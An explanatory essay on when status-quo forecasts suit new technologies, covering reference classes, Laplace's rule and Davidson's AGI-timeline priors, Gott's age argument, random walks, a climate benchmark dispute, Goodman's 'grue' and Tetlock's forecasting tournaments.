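# Status-quo forecasts and new technologies: when expecting things to continue is sound and when it misleads

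## What a status-quo prior is and why it is disputed

A technology that does not exist today will probably not exist in ten years. Inventors and companies propose far more machines, drugs and materials than anyone ever gets to work, and those that do work often take longer than a decade. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a proposal does well to start with a low probability and raise it only on evidence about the proposal itself.

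A prior is the probability a forecaster gives an outcome before weighing the evidence specific to the case. A status-quo prior favours things continuing as before. Few people object to using one to forecast next month's food prices. Using one for new technologies is more contentious, because they are meant to change something and because well-informed people dismissed some of them, including the aeroplane, shortly before they arrived.

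### Where the starting number comes from

The prior usually comes from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Econlib quotes an example from *Superforecasting*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, in which someone has many details about the Renzetti family and has to guess whether it owns a pet. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so. A superforecaster starts with the share of American households that own a pet, about 62%, and only then considers the details about the Renzettis.

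A forecaster takes the outside view by starting from the class of similar cases, and the inside view by reasoning from the particular causes at work in the case. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* cites a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo for the distinction.

The two views can be combined by multiplying odds. Suppose the Renzettis have a fenced garden, and fenced gardens are twice as common among pet owners as among other households (an invented figure). The odds that they own a pet rise from 62:38 to 124:38, or about 77%. If a technology has a prior of 5%, and the evidence is ten times as likely to appear if the technology is on its way as if it is not, the odds rise from 5:95 to 50:95, or about 34%. Someone who starts with a low prior can still come to expect something new, but the prior determines how strong the evidence has to be.

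In *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study that Tetlock ran with funding from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, described forecasting the change in the United Nations food price index for September 2012. Over about the previous year, the index had risen by 3% or more in one month and fallen by that much in three. Based on that record, the participant gave a 30% chance to a move of at least 3% in either direction, 60% to a smaller move and 10% to no change. The participant then shifted ten percentage points from falls to rises because of reports of a drought in the United States. The index rose by less than 3%, which was the most likely outcome in the participant's final forecast.

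Such cases are easy because one month's food prices resemble another's. The same participant could find no obvious class for a question on whether a government force would take the Somali town of Kismayo before November 2012, and offers it as a counter-example to the rule of favouring the status quo. Other cases have too many classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949, in a passage reproduced in *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014), that a single event can belong to many classes, "from which different probabilities will result". Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, call this the individual reference class problem. A robot that folds laundry, for example, belongs with household appliances, with machines that already work in a laboratory, and with products promised within ten years. There is no reason to expect these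 classes to have the same success rate, and no obvious way to choose among them.

People also use the term "outside view" loosely. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, lists practices that people defend as the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and worries that people give other practices undeserved credit because reference-class forecasting is well regarded. One reader replied that the broad distinction is still worth keeping, since some arguments are based on patterns and others on mechanisms. That seems fair, but a forecaster who appeals to the outside view should be able to name the reference class and give the count.

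### A probability is not a preference

Status-quo bias is different from a status-quo prior, though the names are easy to confuse. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) used the term for people's tendency to stick with what they have more often than their preferences among the options would predict.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave decision problems to 486 students. In one version of a problem, the student inherits a large sum of money and chooses among four investments. In another, the student inherits a portfolio with a significant part already in one of the four, and can switch at no significant cost. Across the experiments, students chose an option more often when it was the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolated this effect to an election, which they stress is a metaphor, and calculated that a candidate who would otherwise split the vote evenly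 with a newcomer would win 59% as the incumbent.

Students in the inheritance problem did not have to forecast anything, because the questionnaire gave them the chances of each return. They were still drawn to the investment they had inherited. Another of their examples shows even more clearly the difference between preferring the status quo and expecting it to continue. The West German government had to relocate a small town that lay above a lignite deposit, and its specialists offered scores of possible layouts. The townspeople knew for certain that the town would move, but they chose a layout extraordinarily like the old one, whose streets had grown up over centuries without a plan.

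A person can also want change without expecting it. A doctor, for example, may long for a cure and forecast that none will arrive within ten years. Forecasters themselves blur the terms. *Raising the forecasting waterline* recommends "a conscious status quo bias", although its advice concerns probabilities rather than preferences. The difference matters in argument because a critic who attributes a low forecast to status-quo bias has proposed a motive for the forecast but has not shown that it is wrong.

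### Three meanings of "continuing as before"

People who expect continuity may still disagree about what will continue. Suppose successive measurements of a quantity are 10, 20, 40 and 80. What comes next if things go on as before?

One answer is 80 again. This is level persistence, the assumption that a quantity stays at its present value, and forecasters also call it a no-change forecast. Another answer is 160, because the quantity has doubled at every step. This is trend persistence, the assumption that a quantity keeps changing at its recent rate. (Someone who reads the rate as an amount added, rather than a multiple, would add another 40 and say 120. "The trend" already needs some interpretation.)

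Regime persistence is the assumption that the process behind the trend stays the same, so past patterns of change, including accelerations, remain a guide. It gives no number until the forecaster says what the process is, and growth may slow under one process and speed up under another. If the figures count telephone owners in a valley of 100 households, the next figure cannot exceed 100, however steady the doubling has been. Suppose instead that they record the output of a workshop that spends its earnings on better tools, and that the three doublings took four years, two years and one year. If that pattern holds, the next doubling will take six months.

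A forecast of "no change" can therefore be a forecast of drastic change. If a quantity has gone from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80, predicting that it will stay at 80 means predicting that its growth will suddenly stop. *Raising the forecasting waterline* gives an example. In 2012 the Good Judgment Project asked whether the number of registered Syrian refugees would pass 250,000 before April 2013. The status quo was a rising trend. The count was growing by 1,000 to 2,000 a day, and it passed the threshold about six months before the deadline. Some forecasters had put the chance at 75%, and a few gave 85% or 91% in the last weeks. A participant who had just advised everyone to favour the status quo thought these figures far too low, because a "no" would have required the conflict to end abruptly.

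### The case that persistence fails at the breaks

One side of the dispute accepts that expecting continuity is accurate in ordinary times but argues that it fails at the moments that matter most. In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Zucker calls continuity a reasonable default for most questions on most days, but says it fails in cases unlike any in the record that supports it.

The success of status-quo forecasts in tournaments partly reflects how people choose the questions. According to *Raising the forecasting waterline*, many tournament questions concern possibilities that are prominent in the news, which tempts forecasters to overrate change. One question asked whether Marine Le Pen would cease to be a candidate for the French presidency before 10 April 2012. Her party was reporting trouble in collecting the endorsements that French law requires, but such trouble had kept its candidate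 off the ballot only once before, in 1981. She remained a candidate, so a low starting probability did well. Low starting probabilities may not do as well on questions chosen for other reasons.

Average scores can also hide the problem. Forecasters often measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. A lower score is better. Imagine 100 questions, five of which end in a break from the status quo. A forecaster who gives every break a 5% chance scores 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. But 95% of the first forecaster's penalty comes from the five breaks, which the forecasts did not distinguish from the other questions. A forecaster who gave 40% to ten questions, including the five breaks, and 1% to the rest would score about 0.026. The first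 forecaster's good average reflects how rare breaks are, and does not show whether a more attentive forecaster could have seen them coming.

Such a forecaster would be looking for a discontinuity or a structural break. A discontinuity is a single advance far above what the earlier trend predicted. Its size is the number of years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate, so a jump equal to twenty years of progress is a twenty-year discontinuity. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a data series, which makes a model fitted to earlier data misleading. A discontinuity need not be a structural break, because progress can jump once and then resume its old pace.

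Zucker's largest example is the Industrial Revolution. Income per person had been essentially flat for thousands of years and has grown exponentially in the 250 years since, so a long and consistent record would have misled anyone who relied on it around 1750. His other example is Covid-19, which several news outlets played down in January and early February 2020. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in early February that too little was known to reassure people, though even her bad case was tens of thousands of deaths, and the disease went on to kill millions. Zucker also makes an argument about incentives. A person who warns of an unlikely disaster loses credibility at once, while everyone shares the harm from ignoring it.

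Covid-19 is the weaker of Zucker's examples. Pandemics had happened before, so a forecaster could have reached a higher estimate while still using base rates, by choosing a better reference class. Zucker also argues that even a modest chance of an enormous change should dominate planning. That is a sound reason to prepare for such a change, but not a reason to think it more likely.

### The case that "unprecedented" is an excuse

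Defenders of status-quo priors point out that anyone can call a favoured case unprecedented, because every case is unprecedented in some respect. An enthusiast for a new engine can say that earlier engines used different materials, then that those with the same materials lacked modern computers, and so on until the reference class contains only the new engine. With no past cases in the class, there is no base rate, and earlier failures don't count against the engine. If the predicted date passes without result, the enthusiast can say that the break from the status quo is late. The claim can therefore never be shown to be wrong, and the same reasoning could be used to excuse any bad forecast.

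This fault is called special pleading, which means claiming an exemption from a general rule without a relevant difference that justifies it. Some cases may be exceptional, but the objection is to treating the word "unprecedented" as evidence by itself. The inventor of a real breakthrough and the promoter of a failed one can use the word with equal sincerity. If it does not help forecasters tell the two apart, they should not change their forecast because of it.

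Defenders of exceptions reply that sceptics choose reference classes too. The class of "things that have never happened" has a success rate of zero by definition, and a forecaster who relied on it would have rejected every technology now in use. Kokotajlo describes someone who argued that, because nobody had ever seen AI advance rapidly past human ability, any attempt to understand such an event must rest on the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view works best when there are many past instances to count. The disagreement is therefore partly about who has to produce evidence. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found that both camps in the dispute over extinction risk from AI accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claims were extraordinary.

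### What evidence would bear on each position

The useful evidence for the first position is a record of forecasts made before known breaks. If some people gave those breaks a markedly higher probability than they gave to changes that never came, then breaks are partly foreseeable and a uniform prior ignores useful information. But if those people also predicted dozens of other breaks that did not happen, their success is weak evidence of skill.

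Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on forecasting by judgement concerns geopolitical questions up to two years ahead. In one comparison they cite between superforecasters and other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Many forecasts about technology run for decades, so accuracy over longer periods matters too. Superforecasters' good records also can't be credited to the outside view alone. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks fifteen factors associated with success, in rough order of importance and confidence, and puts use of the outside view twelfth.

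Testing the second position requires a different count, of how often people have declared a technology exempt from the usual pattern and how often they were right. If few were right, that would support the charge that these claims are excuses. A much higher success rate among people who named the relevant difference beforehand, with a date by which it should show, would suggest that some claims of exemption deserve consideration. In Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock’s 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, Tetlock advises each side of a dispute to list in advance the signs that would move it towards the other. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested checking whether people who trust long theoretical arguments about one subject also trust them about others. Trusting such arguments only for a favoured idea may well be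 special pleading, but someone who reasons that way about everything has a track record that others can examine.

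## Formal arguments for persistence and the points where they fail

Counting past successes gives no useful starting probability for something that has never happened. Several arguments from probability theory provide one using only how long a thing has lasted, how many attempts have failed, or what a quantity's value was last year. Each argument assumes that later years resemble earlier ones in a particular way, and new technologies often make that assumption false.

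### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that before the first day all values of that chance from 0 to 1 were equally likely.

The same reasoning works for an event that has never happened. Let p be its chance in any one year. For a given p, the chance of n years in a row without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Nobody knows p, so Laplace's method averages over all its possible values, and the average is 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance of n + T years without the event is 1/(n + T + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that T more years will pass without the event, given that n already have:

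(n + 1) / (n + T + 1)

For the next year alone, T is 1, and the chance that the event happens is 1/(n + 2).

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Researchers usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If they have failed to build AGI in each of the 70 years since, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/72 chance, or about 1.4%, of success next year. The chance that AGI arrives within 30 years is 30/101, or about 30%. It reaches 50% over 71 years and approaches certainty as the period grows. The rule therefore doesn't support the view that AGI will never arrive, even though the only evidence it uses is past failure.

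The rule gives odd results for the first years of a project. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, points out that someone applying it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial, and the ten-year figure falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with monthly ones. Trial length matters less as failures accumulate. After 70 years of failure, the rule gives about a 30% chance of success in the next 30 years whether trials last a year or a month. The initial optimism also fades, but some of it remains after 70 years.

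Laplace's rule assumes that trials are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Tosses of a bent coin are exchangeable, since a head on the third toss is as informative as a head on the seventieth. But researchers in 2026 have machines and methods that nobody had in 1957, so years of research aren't exchangeable, and a failure in 1957 is poor evidence about 2027. In some searches, failure even makes success more likely. If one key on a ring of 100 fits a lock, and someone sets aside each key that fails, the first key has a 1 in 100 chance of fitting. After 70 failures, the next key has a 1 in 30 chance, while Laplace's rule would give 1 in 72.

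### Priors that use a little more information

Davidson keeps Laplace's method of updating but replaces the 50% chance of success on the first trial with a chance of 1/N, which he calls the first-trial probability. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is then 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.

Davidson's central value for a calendar year of AI research is 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He chose it by comparing several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build and notable mathematical conjectures. For the technologies, he listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and allowed for the failures missing from the list. Mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 notable conjectures each year. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person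 could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

With 64 failed years up to 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, while a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives about 4%. After 70 failures, the chance over the next 30 years is 30% under Laplace's rule and about 7.5% under the lower starting probability. Most of the scepticism in the lower forecasts comes from the starting assumption. An initial annual chance of 1/1000 would fall only to 1/1064 after 64 failures. Davidson therefore rejects the common argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried for so long without success. In his framework, a very low forecast requires having believed before the research began that the problem would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

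A trial need not be a year. Davidson also defined one as a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers had done, and as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop a single AI system. If researchers or computation drive progress, a year in which they grow quickly contains more trials than a year in which they grow slowly. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. Computation was growing much faster, because its price was falling while developers spent more on it. His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were:

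| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The count in the last column starts when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, which removes most of the failures. Davidson combined the definitions, gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% probability of AGI by 2036. Plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%. When he also assumed that nobody would build AGI by 2025, his central estimate fell to 4.6%.

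The central estimates in the table differ almost fourfold, although all of them project the past forward. Counting years assumes that discovery depends on how much time passes. Counting computation assumes a stable relation between computation and discovery, which is a form of regime persistence. It also gives the next decade more weight than the last.

Under any definition of a trial, each trial still has the same unknown chance of success. Davidson admits that this is unrealistic. He tested a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades its annual chances were within a factor of two of the simpler model's. But the test assumed that nobody knows how many steps remain. The prior is designed to exclude information such as engineers seeing that nine of ten components work, or that none do. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI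 timelines*, an illustrated explanation of Davidson's model, also objected that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut first trial whose chance of success bears on all later ones.

Evidence about current systems has since moved many forecasts far from such a prior. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing trends now fall in the 2030s. They also warn that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its calibration against, so the size of the move does not show that it was right.

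### Gott's argument from age

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the date of his visit, so he had a 50% chance of being there during the middle half of the Wall's existence. If a quarter of its life had passed, it would last another 24 years, three times its age. If three quarters had passed, it would last about another 2.7 years, a third of its age. He gave even odds that the remaining life would fall between those limits. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit.

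Gott (1993) published the general argument in *Nature*. In its simplest form, the argument gives something that has lasted n years a chance of n/(n + T) of lasting at least T more. Something 70 years old therefore has a 70% chance of lasting another 30 years and a 50% chance of doubling its age. For long records, this formula and Laplace's give nearly equal answers. Gott applied his formula to many things, including Broadway plays, governments and the human species.

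Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, described cases where the formula gives absurd results. A woman on her fiftieth birthday would have an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. A prisoner who knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes wakes to find that 20 have passed. The formula gives a two in three chance that at least ten minutes remain, although the prisoner knows that exactly ten do.

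*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008) later identified the error in Gott's argument. Suppose someone picks a dog at random from all living dogs, without knowing its age. There is a 50% chance that the dog is in the first half of its life, but this is of little use because it does not give a number of years. Once the person learns that the dog is 14, the random choice no longer matters. The age rules out lifetimes shorter than 14 years and leaves the relative odds of longer ones unchanged. Few dogs live to 28, so this one is probably past the midpoint of its life. Gott's formula still holds at a known age for one particular distribution, in which the probability of a lifetime is inversely proportional to its square. That distribution has no typical lifetime, so something of any age has an even chance of reaching twice that age. Caves concludes that the formula is a forecaster's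 best bet only when no time scale can be identified.

Caves also collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department and picked the six that were over ten. For each, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, but when Caves checked in 2008, all six dogs had died and he would have won every bet.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replied that the formula applies to a dog chosen at random, and that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. He also reported a larger test, on the 313 heads of state and government in power when his *Nature* paper appeared. For each leader, the 95% interval for remaining time in office ran from 1/39 of the time already served to 39 times it. The interval was correct in 295 of the 312 cases decided by then, or about 95%, but its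 upper limit is more than 1,500 times its lower limit. For Bill Clinton, then 127 days into his presidency, it ran from 3 days to 4,953. An estimate using the constitution and the records of earlier presidents ran from 226 days to 2,796, and he left after another 2,795. Gott accepts that estimates of this kind can be narrower, and recommends his formula where comparable data are missing.

Applied to technology, the argument relies on how long a technology has been absent, and it isn't obvious when to start counting. If we count from 1956, AGI has been absent for 70 years and has a 30% chance of arriving within the next 30. If we count from the origin of our species about 200,000 years ago, the chance is about 0.015%. Davidson's estimate also depended on the start date. Moving it to 5000 BC cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 4% to 0.2%, because a year in the Bronze Age then counted as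 much as a year in the twentieth century. When he weighted years by population, economic growth or technical progress, the chance rose to about 3%.

People also don't ask about a technology at random times. Gott would not use his formula at a wedding, since the guests are there because the marriage is beginning. Interest in a machine may cluster near its completion. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that more people care about the timing of AI as it approaches. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, the typical person asking will be doing so only about one doubling time before it arrives. This argument is speculative, because interest also surges before disappointments, but it undermines the assumption that people ask at a random point in the wait.

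### Random walks, drift and breaks

For a quantity that moves up and down, the usual argument for level persistence is the random walk, in which each year's change is independent of earlier changes and averages zero. The expected value in any future year is therefore this year's value. Older values don't improve the forecast, because the latest value already includes all the changes that led to it. The forecast's typical error grows with the square root of the number of years ahead.

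If the changes average something other than zero, the series has drift. Suppose an index rises by an average of 1 a year, with random deviations that are typically 5 in any one year. Over one year the drift is small next to the noise, and a no-change forecast does about as well as any other. Over 25 years the drift and the typical accumulated noise both reach 25. Over 100 years the drift reaches 100 and the noise only 50. A method that does well in one-year tests can therefore do badly over decades, even if the series behaves the same way throughout.

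Ignoring drift makes sense when the record is short, because noise in the past data makes any estimate of the drift unreliable. In this example, projecting the estimated drift has a lower average squared error than assuming no change only if the record is longer than 25 years. In general, the record must be longer, in years, than the square of the ratio of yearly noise to yearly drift. With ten years of data, the forecaster would do better on average to assume no change, even though the drift is real. A few years may be enough for steadier series, such as the falling costs that researchers have modeled as random walks with drift.

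These results assume that the average change stays constant. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry, in work that includes *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999), found that shifts in a series' average level or average growth damage forecasts more than other breaks do. Suppose a series has fluctuated around 10 for decades and then moves to around 20. A model estimated on the earlier data will keep predicting a return to 10, and will miss by about 10 each year until someone re-estimates it. A forecaster who repeats the last value misses by about 10 once and is then roughly right. Simple methods can therefore beat elaborate ones after a break, even when the elaborate model correctly described the series before it.

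However, repeating the last value gives no warning of the break. It works because the forecaster gets a new value each year and can start again from there. A government deciding now what power stations it will need in twenty years cannot wait for those values. For a new technology, the record before the break may be all zeros, leaving no variation from which to estimate the drift or the size of a possible shift.

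### A no-change forecast of the climate

Forecasters have also applied level persistence to a quantity with a well-understood cause of change. In *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*, Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009) argued that global temperature varies irregularly on all time scales and that the variations of the late twentieth century "were not unusual". They concluded that a no-change forecast was the right benchmark. In a 2008 draft, *Benchmark forecasts for climate change*, they had tested this forecast on the UK Met Office's annual temperatures from 1850 to 2007. Its average error was 0.18°C at 20 years and 0.24°C at 50. They thought these errors were so small that even perfect forecasts would not help policymakers much.

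They compared the no-change forecast with a warming rate of 0.03°C a year, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had projected in 1992. From 1992 to 2008, the two methods had about the same errors. They then applied the same rate to the years from 1851 to 1975, and its errors were more than seven times as large as those of the no-change forecast. But the panel had projected that rate for a future with high emissions, and people emitted far less carbon dioxide through most of that earlier period than they do now, so a poor fit to the nineteenth century was to be expected. The no-change forecast had a low average error for the same reason, since most of the record on which it did well comes from decades when the cause of warming was weak.

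Robert Fildes and Nikolaos Kourentzes made a more careful case for the forecasters' side in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change* (2011), which compared a Met Office climate model with statistical models more sophisticated than a no-change forecast. The statistical models did well over horizons of up to two decades, and Fildes and Kourentzes recommended combining them with the physics. Their result is a reason not to assume that knowing a cause guarantees a better forecast, because a model can have the right mechanism and still get the size or timing of its effects wrong.

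Temperatures later rose above the no-change forecast. In the Met Office's series, 2024 was more than 0.5°C warmer than 2007, about three times the benchmark's average error at 20 years. El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, raised the 2024 figure, but the underlying trend of roughly 0.2°C a decade alone would have added about 0.34°C, nearly twice that average error.

Green and Armstrong continued to defend their approach in *Forecasting global climate change* (2014), which states a "Golden Rule" that forecasters should be conservative, defined as making proper use of cumulative knowledge without going beyond it. The definition is sensible, but it does not favour their benchmark. Level persistence is a reasonable default for a forecaster who knows nothing about causes, but physicists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and its measured concentration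 was rising steadily. A forecast of constant temperature would be right only if some other process cancelled this effect, and the temperature record alone could not show that one existed.

### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that looking harder at the record can't settle these disputes. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so both descriptions fit all the observations. But projecting "green" leads us to expect that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, while projecting "grue" leads us to expect that they will be blue.

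Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. Suppose "bleen" applies to things examined before the date if they are blue, and to all others if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so to that person "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date. Goodman's own solution was that we project the words we have a history of projecting successfully, which he called entrenched. Philosophers still dispute whether this justifies the habit or only describes it.

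Forecasters face the same choice even when they use only ordinary words. A quantity that has doubled every year until now fits both "doubles every year" and "doubles every year until 2030, then stays level". A machine that nobody has built fits both "never built" and "not built before 2035". Every machine now in use was once unbuilt, and its record up to then looked just like that of a machine that would never be built.

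Entrenchment helps less here than with emeralds. People have projected "green" for thousands of years, but they have much less experience of projecting a two-year-old measure of a machine's ability, and its past steadiness may be an accident of its design. A forecaster has to draw on causes to decide what to project. "Not built before 2035" is a serious forecast only if there is some such reason to favour 2035 over any other date. For example, the machine might need a battery of a certain weight, and batteries might be getting lighter at a known rate that would bring them to that weight in about 2034.

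## Political forecasting tournaments: where expecting no change earned its reputation

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from people whose work involved predicting politics or economics. The 284 participants included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and they made about 28,000 predictions over nearly twenty years. Tetlock reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the first large study of its kind. Much of forecasters' current respect for predictions of no change goes back to that study.

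### Experts against simple formulas

A typical question had three possible answers. *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, gives the example of whether an economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. The expert divided ten points among the answers according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock compared the experts with an imaginary chimpanzee that gave each answer a one-third chance, with formulas that extended the recent past, and with statistical models.

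Dan Gardner and Tetlock wrote in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than formulas that predicted more of the same. Undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse than the experts. Statistical models that predicted a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities did best of all, ahead of the more-of-the-same formulas. According to a passage by Tetlock reproduced in *Book review expert political judgment* (2019), these models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%.

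"More of the same" can also mean either that a level stays the same or that a trend continues. A formula that expects an economy to keep growing at 2% a year assumes level persistence in the growth rate, which is trend persistence in the size of the economy. The formulas' success is therefore not evidence that the economy will stay the same size.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had made the experts look worse than they were. He argued that the questions were hard, and that the answer options left out absurdities, such as growth of a million per cent, which experts would reject but random guessing would not. This is a fair objection to the comparison with chance. But as Collins points out, the formulas are a better benchmark, and the experts did worse than them too. A stronger defence is that the experts had little reason to try hard. They answered anonymously, often without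 much thought, and there was no public winner.

Experts who drew on many ideas and often expressed doubt sometimes slightly beat the extrapolation formulas, while those who applied one big idea to everything did worse than chance. When events surprised them, the first group changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and the second group by 19%.

### The Good Judgment Project

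IARPA later funded a contest designed to bring out forecasters' best performance. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years, from 2011 to 2013, when five research programmes competed on more than 200 questions chosen by the US intelligence community. The subjects included the price of oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. Most questions resolved within about a year, and some much sooner. For example, participants got one question, about September's food prices, barely two weeks before the answer came out.

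The Good Judgment Project won, and its best method for combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts. That method outperformed the simple average of a control group's forecasts by 60%. AI Impacts interprets such percentages as reductions in the Brier score, so a 60% improvement would turn 0.25 into 0.10.

The 86.2% figure is hard to judge on its own. If six out of seven questions ended with no change, someone who always forecast no change would do about as well on that measure. The comparison with the control group is better evidence of skill, because a low rate of change would have helped both groups.

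Training, teamwork and recruiting better forecasters each improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Statistical methods, including one that moved the average forecast further from 50%, added another 35%. Each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Book Review* (2016) that this is a cut-off on a continuous scale, and that nobody has shown superforecasters to be a distinct kind of person. Still, their scores did not fall back towards the average the following year, as they would have if luck alone explained them.

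The project's researchers also found that forecasters underreacted to news more than they overreacted. This is consistent with the advice to favour the status quo, because that advice is about where to start. A forecaster can begin with too high a probability of change and then respond too slowly when evidence arrives.

### How the choice of questions favours "no"

The participant who gave that advice in *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)* found it in a blog post by another contestant, Paul Hewitt, who argued that favouring the status quo would beat most other forecasters. Hewitt traded in a play-money market, so his results were difficult to convert into probabilities. The advice therefore comes from experience in the contest rather than an experiment.

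One of Tetlock's earlier exercises helps explain why people overrate changes that are in the news. Around the time of a Quebec independence referendum, he asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. He then split the possible outcomes into detailed scenarios involving elections, the referendum and economic downturns, and asked how likely each one was. The probabilities for the simple question added up to 1, as they should, but those for the scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the experts who drew on many ideas and had otherwise forecast best. The added detail made the scenarios seem more likely than they should have, and news reports supply many such detailed stories.

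Question selection also protects forecasters from some surprises, because they are scored only on the questions they are asked. Gardner and Tetlock found that *The Economist*'s forecast for 2011 contained no hint of the uprisings in Tunisia, Egypt and other Arab countries, the earthquake and tsunami in Japan, or the killing of Osama bin Laden. The director of US national intelligence said afterwards that analysts had often described the forces that could cause unrest in those Arab countries, but that these had been present for years or even decades. Anyone who expected Egypt's president to remain in office had been right every year since 1981.

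The chance of change also depends on the deadline. If a government has a 3% chance of falling in any given year, it has a less than 1% chance of falling within three months and a 53% chance of falling within 25 years. In a tournament made up of questions with short deadlines, most answers will be "no", even if every government in it eventually falls.

A question's wording determines whether "yes" or "no" stands for the status quo, so counting "no" answers would not measure how often things stay the same. In the question about Syrian refugees, the status quo answer was "yes". Someone has to decide what counts as no change for each question. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) did this for two sets of questions in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Within 25 years, five of 42 questions about countries becoming declared nuclear powers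 and nine of 40 about borders and secession ended in a change, so no change was the right answer to 88% of the first set and 78% of the second.

Even these shares depend on which subjects and countries the researchers chose. They wanted subjects where change was uncommon but not negligible, and they picked countries that a reader of the news could imagine building a bomb or losing territory. If they had included Iceland and Fiji, a larger share of the questions would have ended in no change.

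### A good score that misses every event

The earlier example of five breaks in 100 questions showed how a forecaster who never expects change can get a good average score. Now suppose only three of the 100 questions end in a change. A forecaster who gives every question a 2% chance of change scores about 0.029, and one who gives those three a 50% chance and the rest 2% scores about 0.008.

The second forecaster could also raise eight false alarms, for a total of eleven alarms with three correct, and still do slightly better than a forecaster who raises none. Giving 50% to eight more changes that don't happen raises the score only to about 0.028. A ninth false alarm would eliminate the advantage.

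The Brier score differs little between a low probability and a very low one. If a third forecaster gives every change 0.1%, the score is 0.030, almost the same as for 2%. The logarithmic score separates them better. For each question, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is again better. The forecaster who always says 2% averages 0.137, and the one who always says 0.1% averages 0.208.

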